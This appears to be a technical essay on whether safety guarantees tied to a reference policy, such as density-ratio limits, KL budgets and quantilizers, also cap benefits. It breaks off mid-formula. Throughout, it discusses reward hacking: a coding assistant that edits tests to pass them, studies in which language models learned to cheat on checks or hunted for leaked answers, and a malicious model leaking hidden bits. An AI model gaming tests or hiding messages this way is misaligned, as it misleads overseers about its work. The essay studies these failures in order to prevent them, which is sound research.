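# Do Safety Guarantees Relative to a Reference Policy Also Limit the Benefits?

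## Reference policies and three kinds of guarantee

In machine learning, a *reference policy* is a way of behaving that the designers of an AI system already trust. It may come from a language model before its last stage of training, last week's version of a robot controller, or a human expert. The designers optimize a newer system, which they trust less, for reward but limit how far its behaviour can stray from the reference. If the reference rarely does anything terrible and the new system behaves much like it, the new system will rarely do anything terrible either.

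A system tied to ordinary behaviour may also rarely do anything extraordinarily good. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this early in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, writing that holding an agent close to a familiar policy "limits the upside of RL, since it forgoes optimal policies" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward). They still consider it a reasonable way to try to avoid catastrophe. But they mention the limit only in passing, without estimating how much upside is lost, and their remark concerns only one of several kinds of safety guarantee.

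### Policies and rewards

A *policy* is a rule, usually probabilistic, for what a system does in each situation. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant whose program fails a test can report the problem to the programmer, patch the program, or edit the test so that it passes. The table gives the probability of each action under a reference policy and under a new policy that has had further training.

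| Action | Reference policy | New policy | Density ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report the problem | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the program | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Edit the test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The *true reward* is what the designers want. Editing the test scores −1 because the fault remains and now nobody can see it. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect measure that the system actually optimizes, here the chance that the test passes afterwards. (Patches sometimes fail, hence the 0.9.)

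A policy's *expected return* is the total reward it collects on average. With a single decision this is just the average over actions, so the reference policy has a true return of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and a proxy return of 0.46. The new policy has 0.4 and 0.74. Most of the apparent improvement is illusory, though not all of it. For tasks with many steps, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the standard definition

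$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Two measures of departure

The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The assistant edits tests twice as often under the new policy as under the reference policy, so the density ratio of editing tests is 2.

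The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$0.2 \ln 0.4 + 0.6 \ln 1.5 + 0.2 \ln 2 \approx 0.20.$$

The KL divergence is measured in *nats* because it is computed with the natural logarithm. Suppose an observer doesn't know which of the two policies is acting, and it is in fact the new one. Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as the amount of evidence the observer should expect to gain that the new policy is acting.

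Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is not a true distance, though people often call it one. Its value depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the example gives 0.23 nats instead of 0.20. The order used here, with the new policy first, gives a heavy penalty when the new policy often does something that the reference policy almost never does, and an infinite penalty when the reference policy never does it. Schulman and colleagues use the opposite order, which does not guarantee an infinite penalty in that last case.

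A limit on the density ratio is stricter than a limit on the KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds $\beta$, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln \beta$, because it is an average of the log ratios. But a small KL divergence still allows a very large density ratio. Suppose the reference takes some disastrous action one time in a million, and the new policy takes it one time in a hundred but keeps all other actions in their old proportions. The density ratio for the disastrous action is 10,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

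Over many steps the ratios multiply, so ten actions in a row with a ratio of 2 make a sequence 1,024 times as likely as under the reference policy. The logarithms of the ratios add, so designers can set a *KL budget*, a limit on the new policy's total divergence from the reference policy.

### Why tie a system to a reference at all?

If the designers maximize the proxy, the assistant edits the test every time, which gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of −1. Yet under the reference policy, the proxy has a correlation of about 0.41 with the true reward, because most of the passing tests come from real patches.

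Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true return below the base policy's. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Once training optimizes average speed directly, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under the base policy.

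Writing a better proxy helps only up to a point. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that doesn't merely rescale the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. The remaining option is to shrink the set of policies, which a tie to a reference policy does.

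Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

A more recent experiment resembles the invented assistant. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles along with write access to the test that checks the answer. When they used reinforcement learning to reward eight models for passing the test, two learned to cheat and six got better at arithmetic. They then fine-tuned the honest models on about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and ran reinforcement learning again. The models almost never cheated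 at first, but several learned to, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Going from about 1% to 96% requires a density ratio of nearly a hundred on at least some responses, which a tight limit would have ruled out.

Stronger models still do this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put frontier coding models in an environment from which the answers could not leak, and nearly all of them still searched for the answers in the repository's history or elsewhere on the file system, mostly on the hardest problems.

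### Similarity, harm and performance

So far "safe" has meant roughly "close to something trusted", but authors use the word for at least three different promises.

Under a *similarity guarantee*, the new policy's behaviour stays within a stated distance of the reference policy's, measured by density ratio, KL divergence or some other measure. Its definition does not refer to the consequences of that behaviour.

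A *harm bound* caps only expected harm, either at a fixed amount or at a multiple of the reference policy's. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a fixed amount in *Conformal Policy Control*. The user sets a tolerance for expected loss, and the system pursues reward within it. The classic example of a multiple is the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's actions, ranked by estimated utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers in *New paper* (2015), which includes her result that a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference policy. In the same announcement, MIRI expects such agents to reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI.

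A *performance floor* guarantees that the new policy does no worse overall than the reference. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls such a policy safe. In practice the guarantee is often looser. The version in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) allows a loss up to a stated amount and holds with a stated probability.

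It is easy to run these together because designers so often use the first to obtain one of the others. The link from similarity to harm is a single line of algebra, which Prinster and colleagues also rely on. Write $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, $\pi$ for the new one and $\ell(a)$ for the harm done by action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\ell(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,\ell(a)\right].$$

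If the ratio never exceeds $\beta$ and harm is never negative, expected harm is at most $\beta$ times the reference policy's. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by at most $1/q$, which is where the factor of 10 comes from. The bound depends on harm never being negative. *When to use quantilization* points out that if an action's unmodelled effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no quantilizer except pure imitation has bounded losses. The reference policy's hidden harms might be tolerable only because hidden benefits offset them, and reweighting the actions could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

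The three promises come apart quickly in the coding example. Count each edited test as one unit of harm, so that the reference policy's expected harm is 0.1. These are the lowest and highest true returns that each guarantee allows:

| Guarantee | Lowest true return | Highest true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | 1 |
| Similarity: no density ratio above 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Similarity: KL divergence of at most 0.2 nats | −0.12 | 0.68 |
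| Harm bound: expected harm of at most 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Performance floor: true return of at least 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Both similarity guarantees limit the best possible return as well as the worst. If no ratio can exceed 2, the assistant can patch the program at most 80% of the time, however good patching is. The floor limits only the worst return, so an assistant that always patches satisfies it and gets the highest possible return of 1. The harm bound also leaves the best return achievable, but in this case the designers could name the harm in advance. A bound that must cover harms nobody has thought of is a much stronger requirement.

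Meeting one guarantee also doesn't mean meeting another. An assistant that only reports problems does no harm but falls below the floor. One that patches 65% of the time and edits the test the other 35% exactly meets the floor, but does 3.5 times as much harm as the reference policy.

Similarity to the reference policy limits both harm and benefit, whichever action is bad. Suppose the test was faulty, so that editing it is worth 1 and patching the program is worth −1. The reference policy's true return is now −0.3. A ratio limit of 2 still holds editing to 20% of the time, so the best available return is 0.2. A floor at the reference policy's return would again allow the full 1.

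KL limits work the same way in general. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) by the square root of half their KL divergence. For rewards between −1 and 1, the expected reward can change by at most twice that distance. A KL limit of 0.2 nats therefore allows a change of at most about 0.63 in either direction. This bound is looser than the exact range in the table, but it holds for any set of actions.

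Schulman and colleagues show how to derive a floor on a new policy's return from its similarity to the old policy. They predict the new policy's return from the old policy's data and prove that the real return falls short of the prediction by at most a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. If the prediction exceeds the old return by more than that, the update is an improvement. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) states the inequality with an absolute value, so this way of deriving a floor also gives a ceiling, since the real return can exceed the prediction by at most the same margin.

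### Four families of methods, one question

Four families of methods work by holding a policy near a reference.

- In KL-regularized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a learned model of people's preferences, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage, or sometimes an earlier checkpoint, according to Lambert.
- In trust-region methods the reference is the policy as it stood before the latest update, so it moves as training proceeds.
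- In conservative offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed dataset, the reference is whatever produced the data, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes can be people, hand-designed controllers or several policies at once.
- In imitation-based agents the reference is a trusted person, or more often a learned imitation of one, and Cohen and colleagues show that the difference can matter a great deal.

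For all four, the question is the same. Given a guarantee, what is the largest true return that a policy can still reach? Call this the *benefit cap*:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that satisfy the guarantee and $J$ is the expected true return.

The cap is the return of the best permitted policy, which training may not find. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that ranks the assistant's actions by proxy reward never reports, patches 80% of the time and edits the test 20% of the time. Its true return is 0.6, while the cap for the same ratio limit is 0.8. The 0.2 shortfall comes from the proxy, and a looser limit would not recover it, because at $q = 0.1$ this quantilizer only edits the test.

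How much a similarity guarantee lowers the cap depends on the reference policy. If the reference takes an action with probability $p$, a new policy that always takes it needs a density ratio of $1/p$ and a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. For patching, the ratio is 2.5 and the divergence is 0.92 nats. For a brilliant move that the reference makes one time in a million, the ratio is a million and the divergence is 13.8 nats, the same as for an equally rare catastrophe.

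## Why a limit on every possible harm also limits every possible benefit

Designers who worry about unforeseen harms want a single bound that covers all of them. A limit on the density ratio provides one, but by the same proof it also puts an equal limit on every benefit.

### The theorem and its converse

As before, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\pi$ the new one. Let $t$ be a number no smaller than 1, and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many actions. Then two conditions are equivalent:

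1. $\pi(a) \le t\,\pi_0(a)$ for every action $a$.
2. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$ for every function $c$ that is never negative.

Condition 2 follows from condition 1 by the same algebra that linked similarity to harm. Condition 2 also implies condition 1. For any action $a^*$, we can choose the $c$ that equals 1 for that action and 0 for all others. The expected value of this $c$ is the probability of $a^*$, so condition 2 becomes $\pi(a^*) \le t\,\pi_0(a^*)$. Since $a^*$ can be any action, condition 1 holds for every action.

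The converse matters because it shows that no policy can depart sharply from the reference and still keep every conceivable harm within $t$ times the reference's level. If $\pi$ takes some action more than $t$ times as often as $\pi_0$ does, then a harm that comes only from that action exceeds the bound.

So far $c$ has stood for a cost, but the proof only requires $c$ to be non-negative, so $c$ can also measure a non-negative benefit. If $c$ counts lives saved or theorems proved, the same steps show that the new policy produces at most $t$ times as many as the reference policy on average. The guarantee covers all non-negative functions without distinguishing benefits from harms, so it limits both.

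Suppose an automated research system has a limit of $t = 100$. The middle column shows its reference policy's probabilities on any one task.

| Outcome | Reference policy | New policy, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A major discovery | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A routine success | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Anything the reference policy never does | 0 | 0 |

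A ratio limit of $t$ restricts only the benefits that the reference policy achieves less than once in $t$ tries on average. For example, if the reference succeeds at a task 1 time in 20, a limit of 100 allows the new policy to succeed every time, because 100 times 1/20 is more than 1.

The exact benefit cap is the average true reward over the best $1/t$ of the reference policy's behaviour. If the designers knew the true reward, their best option within the limit would be to keep that part and discard the rest. The coding assistant's cap of 0.8 at $t = 2$ is the average over the best half of the reference policy's behaviour, which consists of all the patches (40 percentage points) and some of the reports (10 points).

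How fast the cap rises with $t$ depends on how the reference policy's results are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the best 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the best 0.01% about 4.0. Raising $t$ from 100 to 10,000 therefore makes the harm bound 100 times as weak but increases the largest possible improvement by about half. Raising $t$ helps much more when nearly all the value lies in one rare event. The probability of the major discovery can grow in proportion to $t$ until it reaches 1 at $t = 100{,}000$, where the permitted probability of disaster is 1 in 10.

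Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a newer guarantee of the same form in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm uses several generative models, some of which may be malicious, and the designers don't know which. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where $s$ is the number of models the designers expect to be safe. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. For every prompt and every set of unsafe responses, the algorithm's probability of giving an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average probability for the $s$ safest models.

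The method is attractive because its designers never have to define "unsafe". But the same bound also limits how often it outputs brilliant responses. Suppose $s = 2$ and $R = 10$, and one of three models finds a mathematical proof half the time while the other two find it one time in a million. The algorithm outputs that proof at most one time in 100,000. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard "unique or seemingly superior outputs" and consider this inherent, since the only model that produces a brilliant output could also be the malicious one.

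### Taylor's quantilizer

If bounding all harms requires a ratio limit, the designers will want the most useful policy that the limit allows, which is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer.

A $q$-quantilizer keeps only the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of what remains by $1/q$. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, it keeps only part of that action's probability. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates the reference, and in the limit as $q$ approaches 0 it always takes the highest-ranked action that the reference ever takes.

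The quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ just meets the ratio limit, and no other policy with the same limit gets more estimated utility. Suppose a policy takes some action while a better one is still below its limit of $t\,\pi_0(a)$. Moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility and breaks no limit. The best policy must therefore fill the top-ranked action to its limit, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Each filled action has $t$ times its reference probability, so the filled actions have total probability $1/t$ under the reference policy, which makes this policy the quantilizer with $q = 1/t$.

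*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of full optimization going wrong, which can also be used to try different values of $q$. A language model gives response A 49% of the time, response B 49% and response C 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The language model's average acceptability is about 0.74. An optimizer that maximizes the reward model's score always chooses C, which has an acceptability of 0.4.

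A quantilizer with $q = 0.51$ keeps A and C and chooses A about 96% of the time. Its acceptability is 0.88, just short of the 0.89 that a perfect ranking could reach under the same ratio limit. At $q = 0.1$ acceptability falls to 0.80, and below about $q = 0.06$ the quantilizer does worse than the original model. The bound on harm holds at all of these settings, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance or help the designers choose $q$.

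The quantilizer keeps C, even though the highest-scoring responses are the most suspicious, because its guarantee has to hold wherever the harm lies. If the harm could be anywhere, dropping C just moves its probability to lower-scoring responses, which might be the harmful ones. Someone willing to make the extra assumption that the reward model's errors are concentrated at the top could cut off the top as well.

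MIRI also considers the objection that an agent that settles for good results might get them by building a maximizer to do the work. The ratio limit applies to this action like any other. If the engineers the reference policy imitates would build one one time in a billion, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most one time in ten million.

Many other ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack this protection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that score each action by a weighted sum of its reward and its likelihood under the demonstrations, and take the highest-scoring one. When actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel, any exact action has probability zero under the reference policy. However heavily the score weights imitation, an agent that picks one exact action has an infinite density ratio,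 so its expected loss has no limit.

### Long sequences of actions

Because density ratios multiply over a sequence, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that chooses anew at every step can reach a ratio of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, after 40 steps.

Steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. Suppose a system chooses 40 times between two equally good wordings, and the reference policy decides each time by a fair coin. If another computer reads the choices as a 40-bit password, the reference policy enters the right one about once in a trillion tries. A policy that, at each step, makes neither wording more than twice as likely as the reference policy does can enter it every time.

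Quantilizing over complete plans avoids the problem, because the factor $1/q$ then applies only once. But at $q = 0.5$, a single factor of 2 has to cover all 40 steps, so the cap on benefit is correspondingly tight. Alternatively, if the total harm is assumed to be a sum of separate harms from independent decisions, quantilizing each decision keeps the expected total harm within $1/q$ times the reference's. The password example violates that assumption, because no single choice does any harm.

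Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities. An imaginary adversary attaches hidden penalties to states, subject to the condition that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a constant $\eta$ times the worst average penalty that the adversary can inflict. This amounts to maximizing

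$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \eta \max_s \frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{0}(s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_0(s)$ are the shares of time, with later steps counting for less, that the two policies spend in state $s$.

The ratio appears because the adversary does best by putting the entire penalty on one state. If the reference spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 5%, the adversary can set the penalty there to 100. The reference then has an average penalty of 1 and the new policy an average penalty of 5. This applies the single-action test from the converse to states. Kosoy shows that a linear program can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time.

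The ratios in this version don't multiply over time, because they compare time spent in states rather than the probabilities of whole histories. But the guarantee covers only harms that add up state by state, so it doesn't cover the password unless the state includes a record of all the choices so far. The same limit applies to benefits, so time in a wonderful state can grow only as much as time in a terrible one, and the agent can never enter a state that the reference never visits. The agent can still produce a long proof built from individually common steps, for the same reason it can produce the password.

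### An optimizer with a few bits to spend

A $q$-quantilizer does only about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output just $\log_2(1/q)$ bits or so, used to pick a plan from a long list drawn at random from the reference policy. On average, one plan in every $1/q$ on the list belongs to the top fraction $q$, so the optimizer only needs to choose among roughly the first $1/q$ plans and output the position of the best one.

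The comparison also works in reverse when the reference policy writes random computer code. A plan that takes $n$ bits to write down turns up about once in $2^n$ draws, so a quantilizer with $q$ somewhat below $2^{-n}$ does at least as well as the best $n$-bit plan. On this view, a quantilizer is an optimizer with a narrow output channel, so any doubts about whether such a channel would contain a superintelligent optimizer also apply to quantilizers.

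The equivalence seems right, but how worrying it is depends on the reference policy. If a coffee-making robot's reference policy is random motor commands, the robot will almost always just twitch on the floor. Making any coffee would require an astronomically small $q$, which would give the optimizer a great many bits. If the reference policy instead imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, $q = 1/4$ is small enough. The optimizer then has two bits for choosing among human attempts, which is very different from having two bits for choosing among arbitrary code.

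The harm bound also holds under the new description. An optimizer that picks one of $n$ fresh draws from the reference can take an action $a$ only if $a$ is among the draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_0(a)$. Its density ratio therefore can't exceed $n$, however it picks. Best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and a reward model chooses one, has the same property. Kalai and colleagues derive a similar limit on secret messages, showing that a malicious model can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits through each response, though the leaks can add up over repeated use.

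Counting bits also shows how tight the benefit cap is. A limit of $t = 100$ allows fewer than seven bits of selection. That is enough to pick the best of about a hundred designs for a new drug, but not to specify a drug that the reference policy had almost no chance of designing.

### When the guarantee covers only some harms

All of this applies to guarantees over every possible harm. Suppose the designers instead list particular harms $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and require the expected amount of each harm $c_i$ to be at most $b_i$. Let $g(a)$ be the benefit of action $a$, and suppose that for some constant $\lambda_0$ and some non-negative weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$,

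$$g(a) \le \lambda_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, c_i(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Averaging both sides over the new policy's actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \le \lambda_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, b_i.$$

So limits on the listed harms also cap the benefit if very beneficial actions always bring enough of those harms. Many choices of weights may satisfy the condition, and each gives a cap. If there are finitely many actions and at least one policy meets all the limits, then some permitted policy reaches the lowest of these caps, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

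For the coding assistant, suppose the only listed harm is editing the test. Patching has a benefit of 1 and causes none of that harm, so $\lambda_0$ must be at least 1. The lowest cap is therefore 1, which the assistant could reach without any guarantee. Now suppose disruption to other programmers is also listed and limited to an average of 0.3 units. Each patch causes 0.5 units of disruption, and the other actions cause none. Setting $\lambda_0 = 0$ and giving disruption a weight of 2 satisfies the condition, so the cap is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. An assistant that patches 60% of the time and reports otherwise reaches this cap.

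A density-ratio limit is the special case in which every action appears on the list as a harm of its own, with a limit of $t\,\pi_0(a)$. The caps then take the form

$$\lambda_0 + t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\max(g - \lambda_0,\, 0)\right].$$

With $\lambda_0 = 0$ and a non-negative benefit, the cap is $t$ times the reference's expected benefit. The lowest cap comes from setting $\lambda_0$ to the cutoff benefit for a quantilizer that ranks actions by $g$. Every benefit is capped because the limit covers every action that could produce it.

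How much a guarantee limits benefits therefore depends on what it counts as a harm. If a chemistry system's guarantee covers only explosions, it doesn't limit the system's search for new antibiotics, provided the search doesn't itself risk explosions. If the guarantee limits the synthesis of any unfamiliar compound to one run in 1,000, the system can make a new antibiotic in at most one run in 1,000, because a new antibiotic is an unfamiliar compound. Broad categories like "anything unusual" are appealing because they cover harms that nobody foresaw, but they also cover most breakthroughs.

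### Hidden losses and hidden gains

Designers who can't list the harms may still know something general about them. Carey studies this case as a robust reward problem. The true reward is the sum of an explicit reward $U$, which the agent sees, and a hidden reward $I$, which it doesn't. The agent knows only that the reference policy's average hidden reward is at least $-k$. This bound reflects the idea that good teachers may forget to mention some mistakes in their instructions, but won't often make those mistakes themselves. The goal is to find the policy with the best guaranteed true return across all hidden rewards that satisfy the bound.

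Suppose first that hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some amount $c$. Extending a result of Taylor's, Carey proves that a $q$-quantilizer's true return is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c,$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's policy. No other policy whose largest density ratio is $1/q$ has a better guarantee, and a policy that ever does something the reference never does has no guarantee at all.

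In the coding example the explicit reward is the proxy. The hidden reward is the difference between the true reward and the proxy, which is 0 for reporting, 0.1 for patching and −2 for editing the test. Its average under the reference policy is −0.16. If the designers know only that $k = 0.16$ and $c = 0.1$, the formula gives these guarantees:

| $q$ | Proxy return | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return |
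| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.50 | −1.00 |

The best guarantee is at $q = 0.5$. Below that, the proxy return barely rises while the possible hidden loss keeps growing.

If instead hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but never worse than $-c$, quantilizers lose their advantage. Always taking the action with the highest explicit reward guarantees that reward minus $c$, and pure imitation guarantees the reference's explicit return minus $k$. No policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers. The published theorem gives the smaller number as the limit, but its proof supports only the larger. For the coding assistant with $c = 2$, optimizing guarantees −1 and imitation guarantees 0.30, so imitation has the better guarantee. With $c = 0.5$, optimizing has the better guarantee,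 at 0.5. The quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ never reports, so in the worst case it misses a large hidden benefit of reporting and takes the full hidden loss on everything else. At $c = 2$ it guarantees −1.08, which is worse than both optimizing and imitation.

When hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, because every other policy takes some action more often than the reference and some other action less often. Suppose the assistant patches 41% of the time instead of 40% and reports 49% of the time instead of 50%. If patching has a hidden reward of $-M/0.4$ and reporting has one of $+M/0.5$, the expected hidden reward is zero under the reference policy but $-0.045M$ under the new policy, and this loss has no limit because $M$ can be any size.

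A density-ratio limit still bounds the total harm and the total benefit separately here, but the difference between them can fall far below the reference's. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have hidden effects worth 1,000 and the other half have effects worth −998, for an average of 1. A policy that takes only the harmful half never exceeds a ratio of 2, and its average is −998. According to MIRI, Taylor recognized that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This may well be the realistic case for an agent with broad influence over the world, since even a small action can have enormous consequences later. Requiring a guarantee in that case leaves the agent no room to improve on the reference.

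### Carey's three games

Most work on quantilizers is theoretical, and the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia page *Quantilization* presents them more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design. But Carey tested them in three standard game environments with altered rewards.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 for every time step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
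| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

He played all the Mountain Car games himself, made the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. To approximate a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction $q$. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for $q$, but the results include values as low as 0.01.

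In all three games the optimizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger values of $q$ did not substantially improve on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the optimizer baseline but only partly true for imitation.

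In theory, quantilizers should instead have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three environments where hidden effects can't be positive and so the only one where a quantilizer has a guarantee. Carey suggests two reasons for gaps between theory and practice: the agents saw only samples from the reference policy, and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer. The samples were certainly small, since the top 1% of the demonstrations comes to about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ didn't consistently raise even the proxy reward, so the networks apparently weren't reproducing the better games they were trained to imitate.

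## How much reward a KL budget can buy in RLHF

Developers of language models seldom limit the density ratio directly. They usually penalize KL divergence, which is only an average of log ratios, so the theorem about density ratios doesn't apply to their models. But if rewards under the reference policy roughly follow a bell curve, a KL budget still caps the possible gain, and the cap grows with the square root of the budget. If extreme rewards are much more common than that, a KL budget may limit neither the gain nor the harm.

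### From human comparisons to a reweighted policy

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate demonstrations of good answers. This model is the reference policy $\pi_0$. It writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and people choose the response they prefer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every response a score $r$ that predicts these choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ is

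$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

so a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score well, minus a charge for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The positive number $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence. The formulas here are for a single prompt, and developers average them over many prompts. The divergence covers the whole response, so 10 nats over 200 tokens (word fragments) averages only 0.05 nats per token.

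This objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right].$$

Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$ and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

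The left side is the objective. On the right, $\lambda \ln Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last term is negative unless $\pi = \pi_\lambda$, when it is zero. So $\pi_\lambda$ maximizes the objective.

We assume for now that the coding assistant's designers know the true reward. With $\lambda = 0.91$, the factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ is 3. The weight on patching triples from 0.4 to 1.2, the weight on editing the test falls from 0.1 to 0.033, and the weight on reporting stays at 0.5. After rescaling, the assistant patches 69% of the time, reports 29% and edits 2%. Its return is 0.67, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.19 nats.

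Penalizing KL divergence from the reference policy with a weight $\lambda$ leads to the same policies as limiting it to a fixed budget. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to trace the highest reward available at every KL budget by varying $\lambda$.

### The square-root limit

The identity also limits how much reward a budget can buy. Since its last term is never positive, every policy $\pi$ and every $\lambda$ satisfy

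$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right].$$

To go further we need to know how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. Let $\mu$ be its average reward. The reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if

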